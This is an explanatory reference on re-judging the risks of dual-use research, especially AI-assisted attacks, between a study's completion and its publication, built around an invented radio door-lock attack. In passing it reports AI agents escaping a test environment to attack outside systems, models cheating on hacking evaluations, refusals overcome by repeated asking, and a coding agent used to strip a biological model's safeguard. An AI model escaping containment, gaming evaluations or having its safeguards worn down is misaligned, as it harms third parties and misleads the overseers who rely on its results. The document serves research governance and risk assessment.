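# Re-evaluating dual-use research findings between completion and publication

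## What can change between finishing a study and publishing it

A dual-use finding is a research result that can help people either protect against a harm or cause it. For example, the owners of an encryption system need to know about a flaw to repair it, but a thief can use the same knowledge to read what the system protects. Computer security, virology and nuclear physics have long produced such findings, and research on artificial intelligence does too. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) classes AI research as dual-use because both AI systems and the knowledge of how to design them can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones.

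In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "information hazard" as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard can come from detailed data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from an idea alone, or from drawing attention to facts that are already public.

Researchers often judge the danger of a dual-use finding once, around the time they decide to write it up, and months of review follow. A reassessment is a fresh judgement of the finding's risks and benefits that they make before publishing.

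An invented case shows how the second judgement can differ from the first. In January a university group finishes a study of a widely sold electronic door lock, which it has found a way to open by radio. The method requires somebody to rewrite the software of a radio chip by hand for each version of the lock, and perhaps a few hundred people in the world can do that. The group reasons that those people could have found the flaw themselves, concludes that the paper would help very few burglars, and in May submits it to a conference. In August a company releases an AI model that rewrites the chip's software on request in twenty minutes. When the conference accepts the paper in September, the group's judgement, which was sound in January, no longer holds.

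The group's manuscript is an attack paper, meaning a paper that shows how to make a system, model or scheme fail. Its text is the same in September as in May, but its uplift has grown. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a finding or tool than with what they already had, so it can change even when the finding doesn't. An untrained burglar who read the paper in January would not have known how to use it, but with the August model he can turn it into a working method. A still better model that could find the flaw from the lock alone would reduce the paper's uplift, because the burglar could get most of the same help by asking the model.

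The kind of model matters too. If it runs only on the company's own computers, the company can watch for requests about door locks and refuse them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision, and once people have copies, nobody can take the ability back.

Papers with reassuring results also need reassessment, because they can do harm by falsely reassuring defenders, even if they contain nothing useful to attackers. Suppose a second group tests the leading AI models in January, finds that none can do the chip work, and writes that lock makers have time. By September, the newest model can do it, and a lock maker who believes the paper will put off a repair that customers need now.

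Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured how often published tests fall behind in this way. The study covered 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Among those whose newest tested model had an identifiable successor, 97% of the 2026 publications appeared after the successor's release, up from 69% in 2023. Gabashvili points out that a newer model may do no better at the task, so the old result may still hold. But nobody has shown that a safety claim based on the older model holds for the models people now use.

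### The stages of publication

A paper typically passes through nine stages.

1. Completion: the authors have their results and a full draft, and hardly anyone else knows of them.
2. Internal approval: a supervisor, a university office or a company's reviewers agree that the work may go out.
3. Submission: the authors send the manuscript to a journal or conference, where strangers read it for the first time.
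4. Preprint: the authors post the paper publicly before peer review is complete.
5. Reviews: referees send their criticisms, and the authors answer them, often with new experiments.
6. Acceptance: the editors or the conference's committee agree to publish.
7. Final version: the authors hand in the corrected text for publication.
8. Artifact release: the authors publish the code, data or model that accompanies the paper.
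9. Talk: one of the authors presents the work, usually to a room that includes people who have not read it.

The order of events varies, especially for preprints and artifacts. Authors can post a preprint on the day they finish, on the day of the talk, or never. USENIX, which runs one of the main computer-security conferences, wants artifacts such as source code, datasets, models, benchmarks and scripts within three days of the paper deadline so that referees can inspect them in confidence. For its 2026 conference, USENIX also began checking, between acceptance and the final-paper deadline, that authors had made their artifacts available.

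Biology has a similar split. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) records a workshop at which Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison contrasted two routes. On the traditional route, publishers set the pace and an AI model typically comes out only with the final paper. On the open route, developers may release a model's code, data and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) at any stage, and some skip journals and post everything on their own website. The door-lock group should decide when to release the code that rewrites the chip separately from when to publish the paper, because a burglar would want the code more.

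Authors can also lose the ability to withhold a finding well before their paper is accepted. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, keeps all submissions public under their authors' names, including rejected and withdrawn ones. Under its author guidelines, nobody can delete a paper after the submission deadline, so anyone with doubts about a paper has to settle them before submitting it.

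Confidential review carries a smaller risk of the same kind. In January 2026 the organisers of CCS, a large computer-security conference, announced on ACM SIGSAC's *ACM CCS 2026* page that intruders had broken into HotCRP, the software that handles its submissions, and downloaded about 500 manuscripts and attachments. The intruders did not obtain the authors' names, but someone could use an attack described in a paper without knowing who wrote it.

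### How long the stages take

Conferences publish most AI research and much computer security research, and they set their calendars in advance. The table gives the time from submission to decision at three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and three security conferences (USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, or NDSS).

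| Conference | Papers due | Decision | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 101 |
| USENIX Security '27, first cycle | 25 August 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 100 |
| IEEE Symposium 2026, first cycle | 5 June 2025 | 9 September 2025 | 96 |
| NDSS 2027, summer cycle | 6 May 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 84 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 82 |
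| NDSS 2027, fall cycle | 19 August 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 77 |

Where the referees at NDSS ask for a major revision, the decision comes 119 days after submission in either cycle.

The wait from decision to public appearance varies much more. The IEEE symposium asks for the final text within a month of acceptance and puts it online immediately, which can be months before the talk in May. USENIX publishes first-cycle papers after the final-paper deadline, 142 days after submission, but holds second-cycle papers until the symposium opens, 197 days after submission. First-cycle authors give their talks almost a year after submitting. At NeurIPS 2026, the main conference opens 216 days after the paper deadline. According to IEEE's *ACM CCS 2026* listing, that conference takes place ten months after its first deadline.

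Journals take about as long. At the Royal Society, the median time from submission to online publication in 2025 ranged from 140 days at *Biology Letters* to 258 days at *Proceedings A*, according to its *Publishing times* page. Among the 545 journal articles on language models for which Gabashvili had usable dates, the median was 137 days, and 25 articles took a year or more.

All these measurements start when the paper reaches the journal or conference that finally accepts it. They leave out time spent on earlier rejections, and USENIX does not let authors resubmit a paper rejected in the first cycle to the second. They also leave out the research and writing. In Gabashvili's sample, the newest model each article tested was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the article, more than twice the time that review and production then added. Part of that age may reflect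 authors who chose an older model at the start or had already tried another journal. Still, faster review would remove only the smaller part of the delay. Authors who reassess a finding therefore need to check how old its evidence was at submission, as well as what has happened since.

### What changes in the meantime

AI has been advancing quickly relative to these intervals. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared the conference calendar with estimates that the capabilities of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) double about every seven months. A conference cycle lasts nearly seven months from submission to presentation, so on those estimates the agents available to an attacker become roughly twice as capable in that time.

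According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the median paper evaluating AI tested a model about 10 points behind the best of its day on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of model ability. The best models' scores were rising by about 12.5 points a year, so the gap amounts to nearly ten months of progress. *Frontier Lag* itself stopped collecting papers on 1 April 2026. Only 23 days later, on 24 April, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to developers and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model, V4 Pro.

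In medicine the lag has grown. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found, across 5,775 records, that the average time between a model family's release and the publication of studies using it rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Medical researchers do move to newer models, and the lag would have reached almost three years if they had kept to their 2023 mix of model families. These studies show that a judgement about what AI can do, if it rests on tests that were current when the authors ran them, is likely to be out of date by the time the paper appears. None of the studies measured danger, and most of the papers they counted have nothing to do with attacks.

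Progress in AI is only part of what can move. For a finding like the door-lock attack, five things can change between completion and publication:

- Public tools improve, as when the August model does work that only a specialist could do in January.
- The attack gets cheaper, often because AI itself has, and Brundage and colleagues expected lower costs to widen the set of people who can attack, the rate at which they do it and the range of targets.
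- Defenders get a repair, if the lock maker writes new software and its customers install it.
- Another group publishes the same flaw, after which the first group's silence protects hardly anyone.
- The authors learn more about their own result, perhaps because a referee's question sends them back to the laboratory, where they discover that the method also opens a rival brand or that it fails on half the locks in use.

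Better tools and cheaper attacks usually make publication more dangerous. A repair makes it safer, and a rival publication removes most of the reason to wait. What the authors learn can raise or lower the risk. Several of these changes can also happen together. If the lock maker ships its repair in the same month that the AI model comes out, the risk in September depends largely on how many doors already have the new software. A reassessment can therefore lead the group to publish earlier or later than planned, or in more or less detail.

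## Working out who could use the finding now

When the door-lock group finished its study in January, it estimated that a few hundred people could carry out the attack. To redo the estimate in September, the group should list what the attack requires, mark the requirements that current AI models supply, and test its answers on the newest models. It should then compare the result with what the same people could do without the paper, and record the date and the models it tested.

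### What the attack needs

Most attacks need skill, money, computing power, access and time. Access covers anything the attacker has to reach or own before starting, such as a password, a biological sample or a particular machine. For the invented lock attack, the list might look like this:

| Need | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Years of experience with radio chips | Ability to follow instructions |
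| Money | $6,000 for a specialist's work on each lock version, plus a $60 radio | $20 for a month's use of the August model, plus the radio |
| Computing power | A laptop | A laptop |
| Access | A lock of the same version to practise on, and a place beside the door | The same |
| Time | Two weeks for each lock version | Twenty minutes for each lock version |

The model has removed most of the need for skill, money and time, but the burglar still has to stand beside each door, which limits how many homes one person can enter in a night. An attack that works over the internet has no such limit, so the same improvement in AI would put far more people at risk.

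Words like "expert" are too vague for comparing assessments made eight months apart. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ties its labels to years of experience. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels for 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience. Another 25 suit an apprentice with about one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and eight an expert with more than ten. If the lock group writes in January that using its finding would take a practitioner, it can ask in September whether an apprentice with a good model could now do it.

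### Which needs current models supply

A model can help a great deal with a task and still leave the hard part to a person. In *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research (finding, proving and repairing flaws in software), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) grade AI systems by how much work they leave to the human. At level A0 the system contributes nothing. The table gives the other five levels, with an inference about what each would mean for an attacker.

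| Level | What the AI system does | Who could then carry out the task |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | Someone who could nearly do it already |
| A2 | Performs the steps that a person specifies | Someone who knows what the steps are |
| A3 | Plans and runs the task, but needs help with setting up or when it gets stuck | Someone who can recognise a failure and fix it |
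| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without help | Almost anyone who has the system and the target |
| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | Anyone who can give it a general aim |

In January the best models might have reached A1 or A2 on the chip work, which would have helped only the specialists, but the August model reaches A4.

Lbath and colleagues count a system as reaching a level only when most of its results hold up. That rule is sensible for someone who must check a thousand reported flaws, but it can be too strict for judging what attackers could do. An attacker may be able to test each attempt on his own copy of the target, and he needs only one to work. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of working, thirty attempts give him about a 96% chance of at least one success.

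The survey also groups systems by who can access them: the developer's own staff, selected partners, anyone who signs up, or, for open-weight models, anyone at all. A model that only its developer's staff can use adds few people to the estimate, however capable it is.

How much an attacker could get from a model that the public can sign up for depends largely on whether the model refuses to help. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The group should therefore mark each need twice, once assuming that the safeguards hold and once assuming that the attacker gets past them. A single mark would either ignore the safeguards or assume that they always work.

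### Testing the answer safely

The group should test both the best model that the public can sign up for and the best open-weight model, since different people will use them. Starting with the open-weight model makes sense because the group can run it on its own computers without showing anyone the unpublished attack, whereas everything typed into a hosted model goes to the company that runs it.

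These tests can harm people who have nothing to do with them. Lbath and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI used an unknown flaw to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI has disclosed that agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during one of its own routine hacking tests. The lock group should use only locks that it owns, in a room where the radio cannot reach anyone else's door. It should keep the test computer off the internet or let it connect only to the hosted model. If a successful test would create something dangerous, such as a pathogen, researchers should try a harmless task of similar difficulty instead.

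A model may fail only because the test gave it too little computing. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when they are allowed to use more. A model that fails on a $10 budget might succeed on $500, which many criminals could afford. Successes need checking too, because AISI has also found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. For the lock group, this means having somebody see the lock open.

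Testers also need to persist when a model refuses, because a group that stops at the first refusal will underestimate what a patient attacker can get. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task from AISI, and AISI got past the refusal by asking a few more times.

The next step is to find out how much the paper itself adds. Suppose the group recruits forty computing students who have never worked on locks, divides them at random into four sets of ten, and gives each student a day to open one. These invented results show how many succeed:

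| | Without the August model | With the August model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the paper | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the paper | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For people like these, the paper's uplift was zero in January and is seven in ten with the August model. If a later model did as well without the paper, the uplift would return to zero, but the locks would be no safer.

Trials with people take time and money, though Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one with biology novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. A cheaper substitute, feasible in a week, is to run the model alone on the task, perhaps thirty times with the manuscript and thirty times without, and compare the success rates. This leaves out the mistakes a human novice would make, but it shows whether the manuscript supplies something the model lacks.

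Finally, the group records the date, the exact version of each model, whether the safeguards were on, the budget, the number of tries, and what tools the model had. Without those details, nobody can tell later whether a note that "current models cannot do this" still applies.

### Updating the cost

Money is the easiest need to update on paper. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated in September that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has been falling about 13-fold a year. If an attack's whole cost is AI use, and it cost *C* dollars at completion, then after *m* months the estimate is:

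*C* ÷ 13^(*m*/12)

If an attack cost $20,000 when its finders completed their study, and that cost falls 13-fold per year, the attack costs about $3,600 after eight months ($20,000 divided by 13^(8/12), or about 5.5). The cost falls by roughly 19% each month.

This is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI measured the price of reaching benchmark scores, not of carrying out attacks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with short answers. An attack may take hours of work against a system that behaves unexpectedly, so a cheap model that matches an older one on a benchmark may still fail at the attack.

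Prices also fall at different rates for different tasks. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it was 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At that pace, the $20,000 attack would cost about $1,050 after eight months.

Hacking tests give a closer comparison, and the rate at which prices fall varies just as widely there. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, while GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released four months later, cost $6.12. At that rate, the price would fall about 15-fold in a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. But Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents, a 45-fold fall. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so some of the difference may come from how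 companies price their models.

Most attacks also have costs that AI does not reduce. If $8,000 of the $20,000 pays for radio equipment and practice locks, only the other $12,000 shrinks, and the total after eight months is about $10,200.

The formula doesn't apply where no model could do the work at completion. In January the lock attack needed a specialist, whose fee would not fall 13-fold in a year. Once the August model could do the job, the price of that work dropped from $6,000 to almost nothing. The formula is therefore most useful for deciding when to test again. If, by the formula's estimate, a teenager could now afford an attack that only organised criminals could afford in January, the group should run the attack on a current model and measure the actual cost.

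### A sudden jump on a hard test

In the autumn of 2026, AI models went from never solving one hacking test to solving it every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the results. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated company network on which testers can measure attacks safely. The models had to break into it without human help.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The network follows many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find, but the designers planted none in this one.

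| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also quotes Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, who had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

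In April, the best models were much less capable. AISI reported that month that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a smaller and weakly defended network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The conditions of the test favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results do not describe the models as the public gets them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run. The comparison with real networks depends on how much the error helped, but the error doesn't explain why the two newer models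 succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, unless only they could exploit it.

Other measurements show a large but more gradual improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two model generations on a graded set of challenges involving real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

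The two sets of results are compatible, because an attacker who must complete many steps in a row gains a lot from a small improvement in each. In a 32-step attack where one failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 3% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 72%. Real agents can go back and retry, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how steady progress can turn an attack that almost never works into one that usually does within a single period of peer review.

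Researchers need to look at partial success in their own tests. If a model completes 28 of an attack's 32 steps in May, they should note which four steps the model failed and retest those with each important release, rather than write that AI cannot carry out the attack and not check again until September.

They should also watch general-purpose models, even those not marketed for security work. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy. One task in the same round of tests resembled the lock group's chip work. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took under eleven minutes to solve a reverse-engineering problem (working out how a program functions without its source code) that might take a human expert about 12 hours.

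### The wider trend

The trend across vulnerability research supports the same conclusion, which matters because a single network could be unrepresentative. Lbath and colleagues gathered more than 50,000 sources and used AI agents to extract what systems had done on real software. Two of them then checked every dated step in the resulting map. In early 2024, language models mostly carried out steps that people had specified (A2). By October 2025, AI agents had found, proved and repaired flaws without human help (A4). By November 2026, even systems built on open-weight models were finding and proving flaws at A4 with about the accuracy of an expert.

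The institute has measured this progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks the best models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models could handle tasks about three times as long after eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projection.

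Public records of software flaws have changed as well. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly catalogued flaws from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of different people and organisations credited with finding them grew 2.6-fold, and 70% of the credits went to first-time finders. This is the best sign in the records that more people can now find such flaws, but it is indirect, because few entries name the tool used and most of these finders were presumably trying to help.

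Attack records had not changed in the same way. Among flaws that the US government lists as exploited within 90 days, the median time from publication to listing stayed at two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, even though laboratories have shown that AI can build working attacks from public fixes within hours. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be keeping up with the extra findings, or that attackers may not yet use these systems on a large scale.

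Those records stop in mid-July, and attackers seem to have become more active since. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Centre attributes much of the fall in attackers' costs to freely available hacking software, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new.

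Attackers who are doing well with old weaknesses may ignore a difficult method for exploiting a new flaw, at least for a while. Once the method is public, though, the same software could apply it to thousands of targets. So the estimate should keep the number of people who *could* use the finding separate from the number who probably *will*. Models change the first number quickly, and a laboratory test can measure only that one.

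### How soon open-weight models catch up

An ability that only a hosted model has today will probably reach open-weight models eventually. The authors of an attack paper need to know whether that is likely to happen before or soon after publication. Recent estimates of the lag differ, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Comparison | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
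| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | GLM 5.3 against the best US models | About 4 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks since 2024 | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented expert-level use on real software | About 14 months |

Lbath and colleagues, who also report the US centre's figure, treat the 14 months as an upper limit, because a model counts only after someone has used it on real software and published the result. For the best recent models, four to eight months is the more useful range. The gap has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

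The lag can be short even after a big advance. In July the institute warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the advance Mythos Preview made in April. GLM 5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 turned browser flaws into complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

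Researchers writing an attack paper can use this lag to plan. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to eight months, one of similar ability will arrive between mid-March and mid-July 2027. A paper submitted to ICML in January 2027 gets its decision on 3 May, near the middle of that period. The researchers should ask now what their finding would let people do if everyone had a model as capable as Astra without safeguards, and check in May whether such a model has been released. The forecast could easily be wrong by several months, because it depends on when a few developers decide to release their models.

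### When something better is already public

Sometimes the comparison shows that a finding adds little, because people who want to do harm already have something better. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black of GovAI, which studies AI governance, used this argument to justify publishing a worrying result in 2026. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, they report that one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used an AI coding agent over a weekend to undo a safety measure in Evo 2, a biological AI model that anyone can download.

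The authors published mainly because other public models already did better than the altered Evo 2 on certain tasks relevant to misuse. A malicious person would gain nothing by copying the experiment when he could download a stronger model. The authors had chosen the task with this in mind. At least two earlier papers had also shown that the safety measure could fail, and Evo 2's developers had acknowledged this. The authors weighed this small risk against the value of warning developers who rely on such measures. Those developers are assuming that removing the measures takes rare skill, and the authors warned that coding agents are making that assumption unsafe. Before publishing, they showed a draft to AI companies, government bodies and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication.

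The argument works only if the other models are at least as good at the particular task a malicious person cares about, and if the same people can get and use them. A better model that is expensive to run or needs a specialist would not make a cheap model that is easy to use harmless. Righetti and colleagues say that the alternatives are public and open-source, which covers access. But they claim better performance only on "certain misuse-relevant tasks", so readers have to trust that these are the tasks that matter.

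The existence of better models also has little bearing on the experiment's more general lesson, that a coding agent can help someone without biological training defeat a safeguard. That lesson will apply to stronger models if their developers protect them in the same way. Righetti and colleagues say this themselves, and it is why they wanted developers to know about the result. In Bostrom's terms, the danger comes more from the idea and the attention it attracts than from the altered model. The case for publishing then depends on developers acting on the warning faster than attackers do.

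A more general objection is that small additions can add up. Suppose an attack takes a novice 100 hours, and ten successive papers each cut the remaining work by 15%. Every author can truthfully say that their paper leaves most of the difficulty in place, but after the tenth, the attack takes about 20 hours. Because each group counts the earlier papers as already public when it makes its comparison, no group has to account for the total reduction.

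In the GovAI experiment, Righetti and colleagues note that their work was easier than an earlier team's because other researchers had published useful code in the meantime. They had no control group, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to that code and how much to the AI agent. Whoever released the code may well have judged, reasonably, that it added little risk on its own.

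A short paper with little originality can also provide enormous uplift if it supplies the last missing component of an attack. For example, if an attack needs five components and four are public, a paper that supplies the fifth makes the attack possible for the first time.

The objection doesn't show that authors should hold back every small contribution. Ten papers that describe the same trick do about as much harm as one, and keeping the tenth secret protects nobody. A long history of careless publication also doesn't make the next paper more harmful. But it is a mistake to treat a paper that saves attackers 15% of their work as harmless. Its benefit to defenders should be large enough to justify the harm.

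Authors can guard against that mistake by making the comparison twice, once with what is public today and once with what was public at a fixed earlier date, such as when they began the study. They should also check whether the finding supplies a missing component. If today's comparison shows almost no uplift but the earlier one shows a lot, the public has become much more capable of causing harm since the earlier date. Editors and funders who see many such papers are better placed than a single research group to notice this pattern.

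## What a delay gains and what it costs

Suppose the door-lock group has found that its paper would now let untrained burglars open the lock. The group still has to ask whether holding the paper back would protect anyone. Doing so would keep the method from burglars who could not have found it themselves, but it would also delay the warning to landlords and lock makers who could have acted on it.

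### Whom publication helps

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out how to compare the two effects. For attackers, they first consider "counterfactual possession", which is whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or hearing it from one another. They then ask whether attackers could use the knowledge, which depends on whether they read research at all and on how much skill and equipment they would have to supply themselves.

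The people who gain most from a paper are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the finding but not to discover it. In January nobody was in that zone for the lock attack, because the few hundred chip specialists could discover it themselves and ordinary burglars couldn't carry it out even with the paper. The August model put burglars in the zone by enabling them to apply the paper. If a model could find the flaw from the lock alone, burglars would no longer need the paper.

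Defenders, too, may already know what the paper would tell them, or be unable to use it. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a fix after publication, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone who needs it.

The answers differ greatly between fields. Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and many users receive the patch automatically. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand in each building. The hypothetical door lock is easier to fix if it can be updated over the internet than if somebody has to visit each door.

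Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the popular argument that another group will soon publish the same result anyway. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, the result may come out sooner than any of them wanted. This is a good reason to disregard papers that friendly rivals haven't written yet, since the groups could agree to wait. But waiting can't undo the harm from a rival paper that is already public, and attackers won't agree to wait.

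### Whether openness protects less in AI

In 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for several months. Critics of that decision used an argument from computer security, where publishing a flaw often gets it fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing after this dispute, doubted that the argument applied to AI.

Their main reason was that misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can stop people from treating a familiar voice as proof of identity. Software that detects AI output has limits. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that got past one round of filtering were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Detecting fake voices might require monitoring everyone's calls.

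Shevlane and Dafoe also thought that the defenders were often large technology companies with enough researchers to discover the same things themselves. Most wrongdoers had no such staff, so they would learn more from a paper than the defenders would. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

The argument about social habits still holds in 2026, because a better model makes a fake voice cheaper to produce but gives the listener no new way to recognise his boss. The argument doesn't cover every AI finding, though. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct a weakness for all its users at once, if it knows how, but nobody can correct every copy of an open-weight model. A paper on defeating a hosted model's safeguards is therefore more like a report of a website flaw, while a similar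 paper on an open-weight model is closer to the master-key attack.

The argument about who could make a discovery unaided is weaker now. Shevlane and Dafoe expected that very few people outside AI research could have a paper's original insight, and that leaving out the code would hinder the least capable attackers. AI agents can now supply much of the skill these people lack. This increases both the number of people who can use a paper and the number who don't need it. Authors have to measure the net effect for their own finding.

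Software security has also become a less reassuring comparison. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) say that telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the maker must be able to patch it before someone else finds it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an attack. The researchers argue that AI strains all three, because others can rediscover a flaw sooner, so keeping it secret helps less, and attackers can reverse-engineer a patch faster, which makes disclosure more dangerous. Software is therefore somewhat closer to how Shevlane and Dafoe describe AI, as a field where a fix may come too late or not at all.

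### A rule for when to stop waiting

A short formula shows how these considerations pull against each other. It is this reference's own illustration, not a published model, and the amounts of harm and benefit in it are invented. The group keeps waiting as long as

*h*(*t*) · exp(−*λt*) > *b*

Here *t* is the number of months since the group finished the study, and *h*(*t*) is the harm that publication would add each month if attackers didn't already have the finding. Attackers rediscover it at a monthly rate *λ*, so exp(−*λt*) is the chance that they still lack it after *t* months. If they have it, publication adds no harm.

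The last term, *b*, is the benefit lost in each month of waiting, measured in the same units as the harm. It includes the precautions that people don't take because nobody has warned them. It should also include benefits that Shevlane and Dafoe leave out of their security comparison, such as the progress other scientists could have made with the result.

Suppose the harm starts at 10 units a month and grows 13-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates AI costs fall, and that each month of delay loses 4 units of benefit. The table compares two rates of rediscovery. In one, the chance that attackers still lack the finding halves every two months (*λ* ≈ 0.35). In the other, it halves about every 14 months (*λ* = 0.05).

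| Months waited | Monthly harm if attackers lack the finding | Expected added harm, half-life of two months | Expected added harm, *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 5.9 | 19.3 |
| 6 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 26.7 |
| 8 | 55.3 | 3.5 | 37.1 |

With the two-month half-life, waiting is no longer worthwhile after about 6.9 months, when the expected harm falls below 4. With *λ* at 0.05, the harm grows faster than secrecy decays, so waiting remains worthwhile until a repair is available.

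The dividing line for *λ* is the growth rate of the harm, ln(13)/12, or about 0.21 a month, which corresponds to a half-life of about 3.2 months. A group that is confident its secret will last much longer than that doesn't need a precise value of *λ*, because the rule gives the same answer for every value below the line.

How long a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how fast the harm is assumed to grow. If the harm stayed at 10, waiting with a two-month half-life would stop being worthwhile after only 2.6 months. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI would not necessarily lead to 13 times as many burglaries if someone still has to go to each house.

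The rule's most serious omission is that it ignores how publication can speed up the repair. Suppose *λ* is 0.05, and the lock maker would need a year to repair the lock if nobody published, but only two months under the pressure of a public paper. Suppose also that either repair ends the harm completely. Publishing at once then causes about 25 units of harm over the two months. A year of silence loses 48 units of benefit and adds about 187 units of expected harm from attackers who find the flaw themselves, if their discovery spreads as widely as a paper would. Even if a private rediscovery did only a tenth of that harm, the total loss from silence would be 67 units, so the rule is wrong to recommend waiting in this case.

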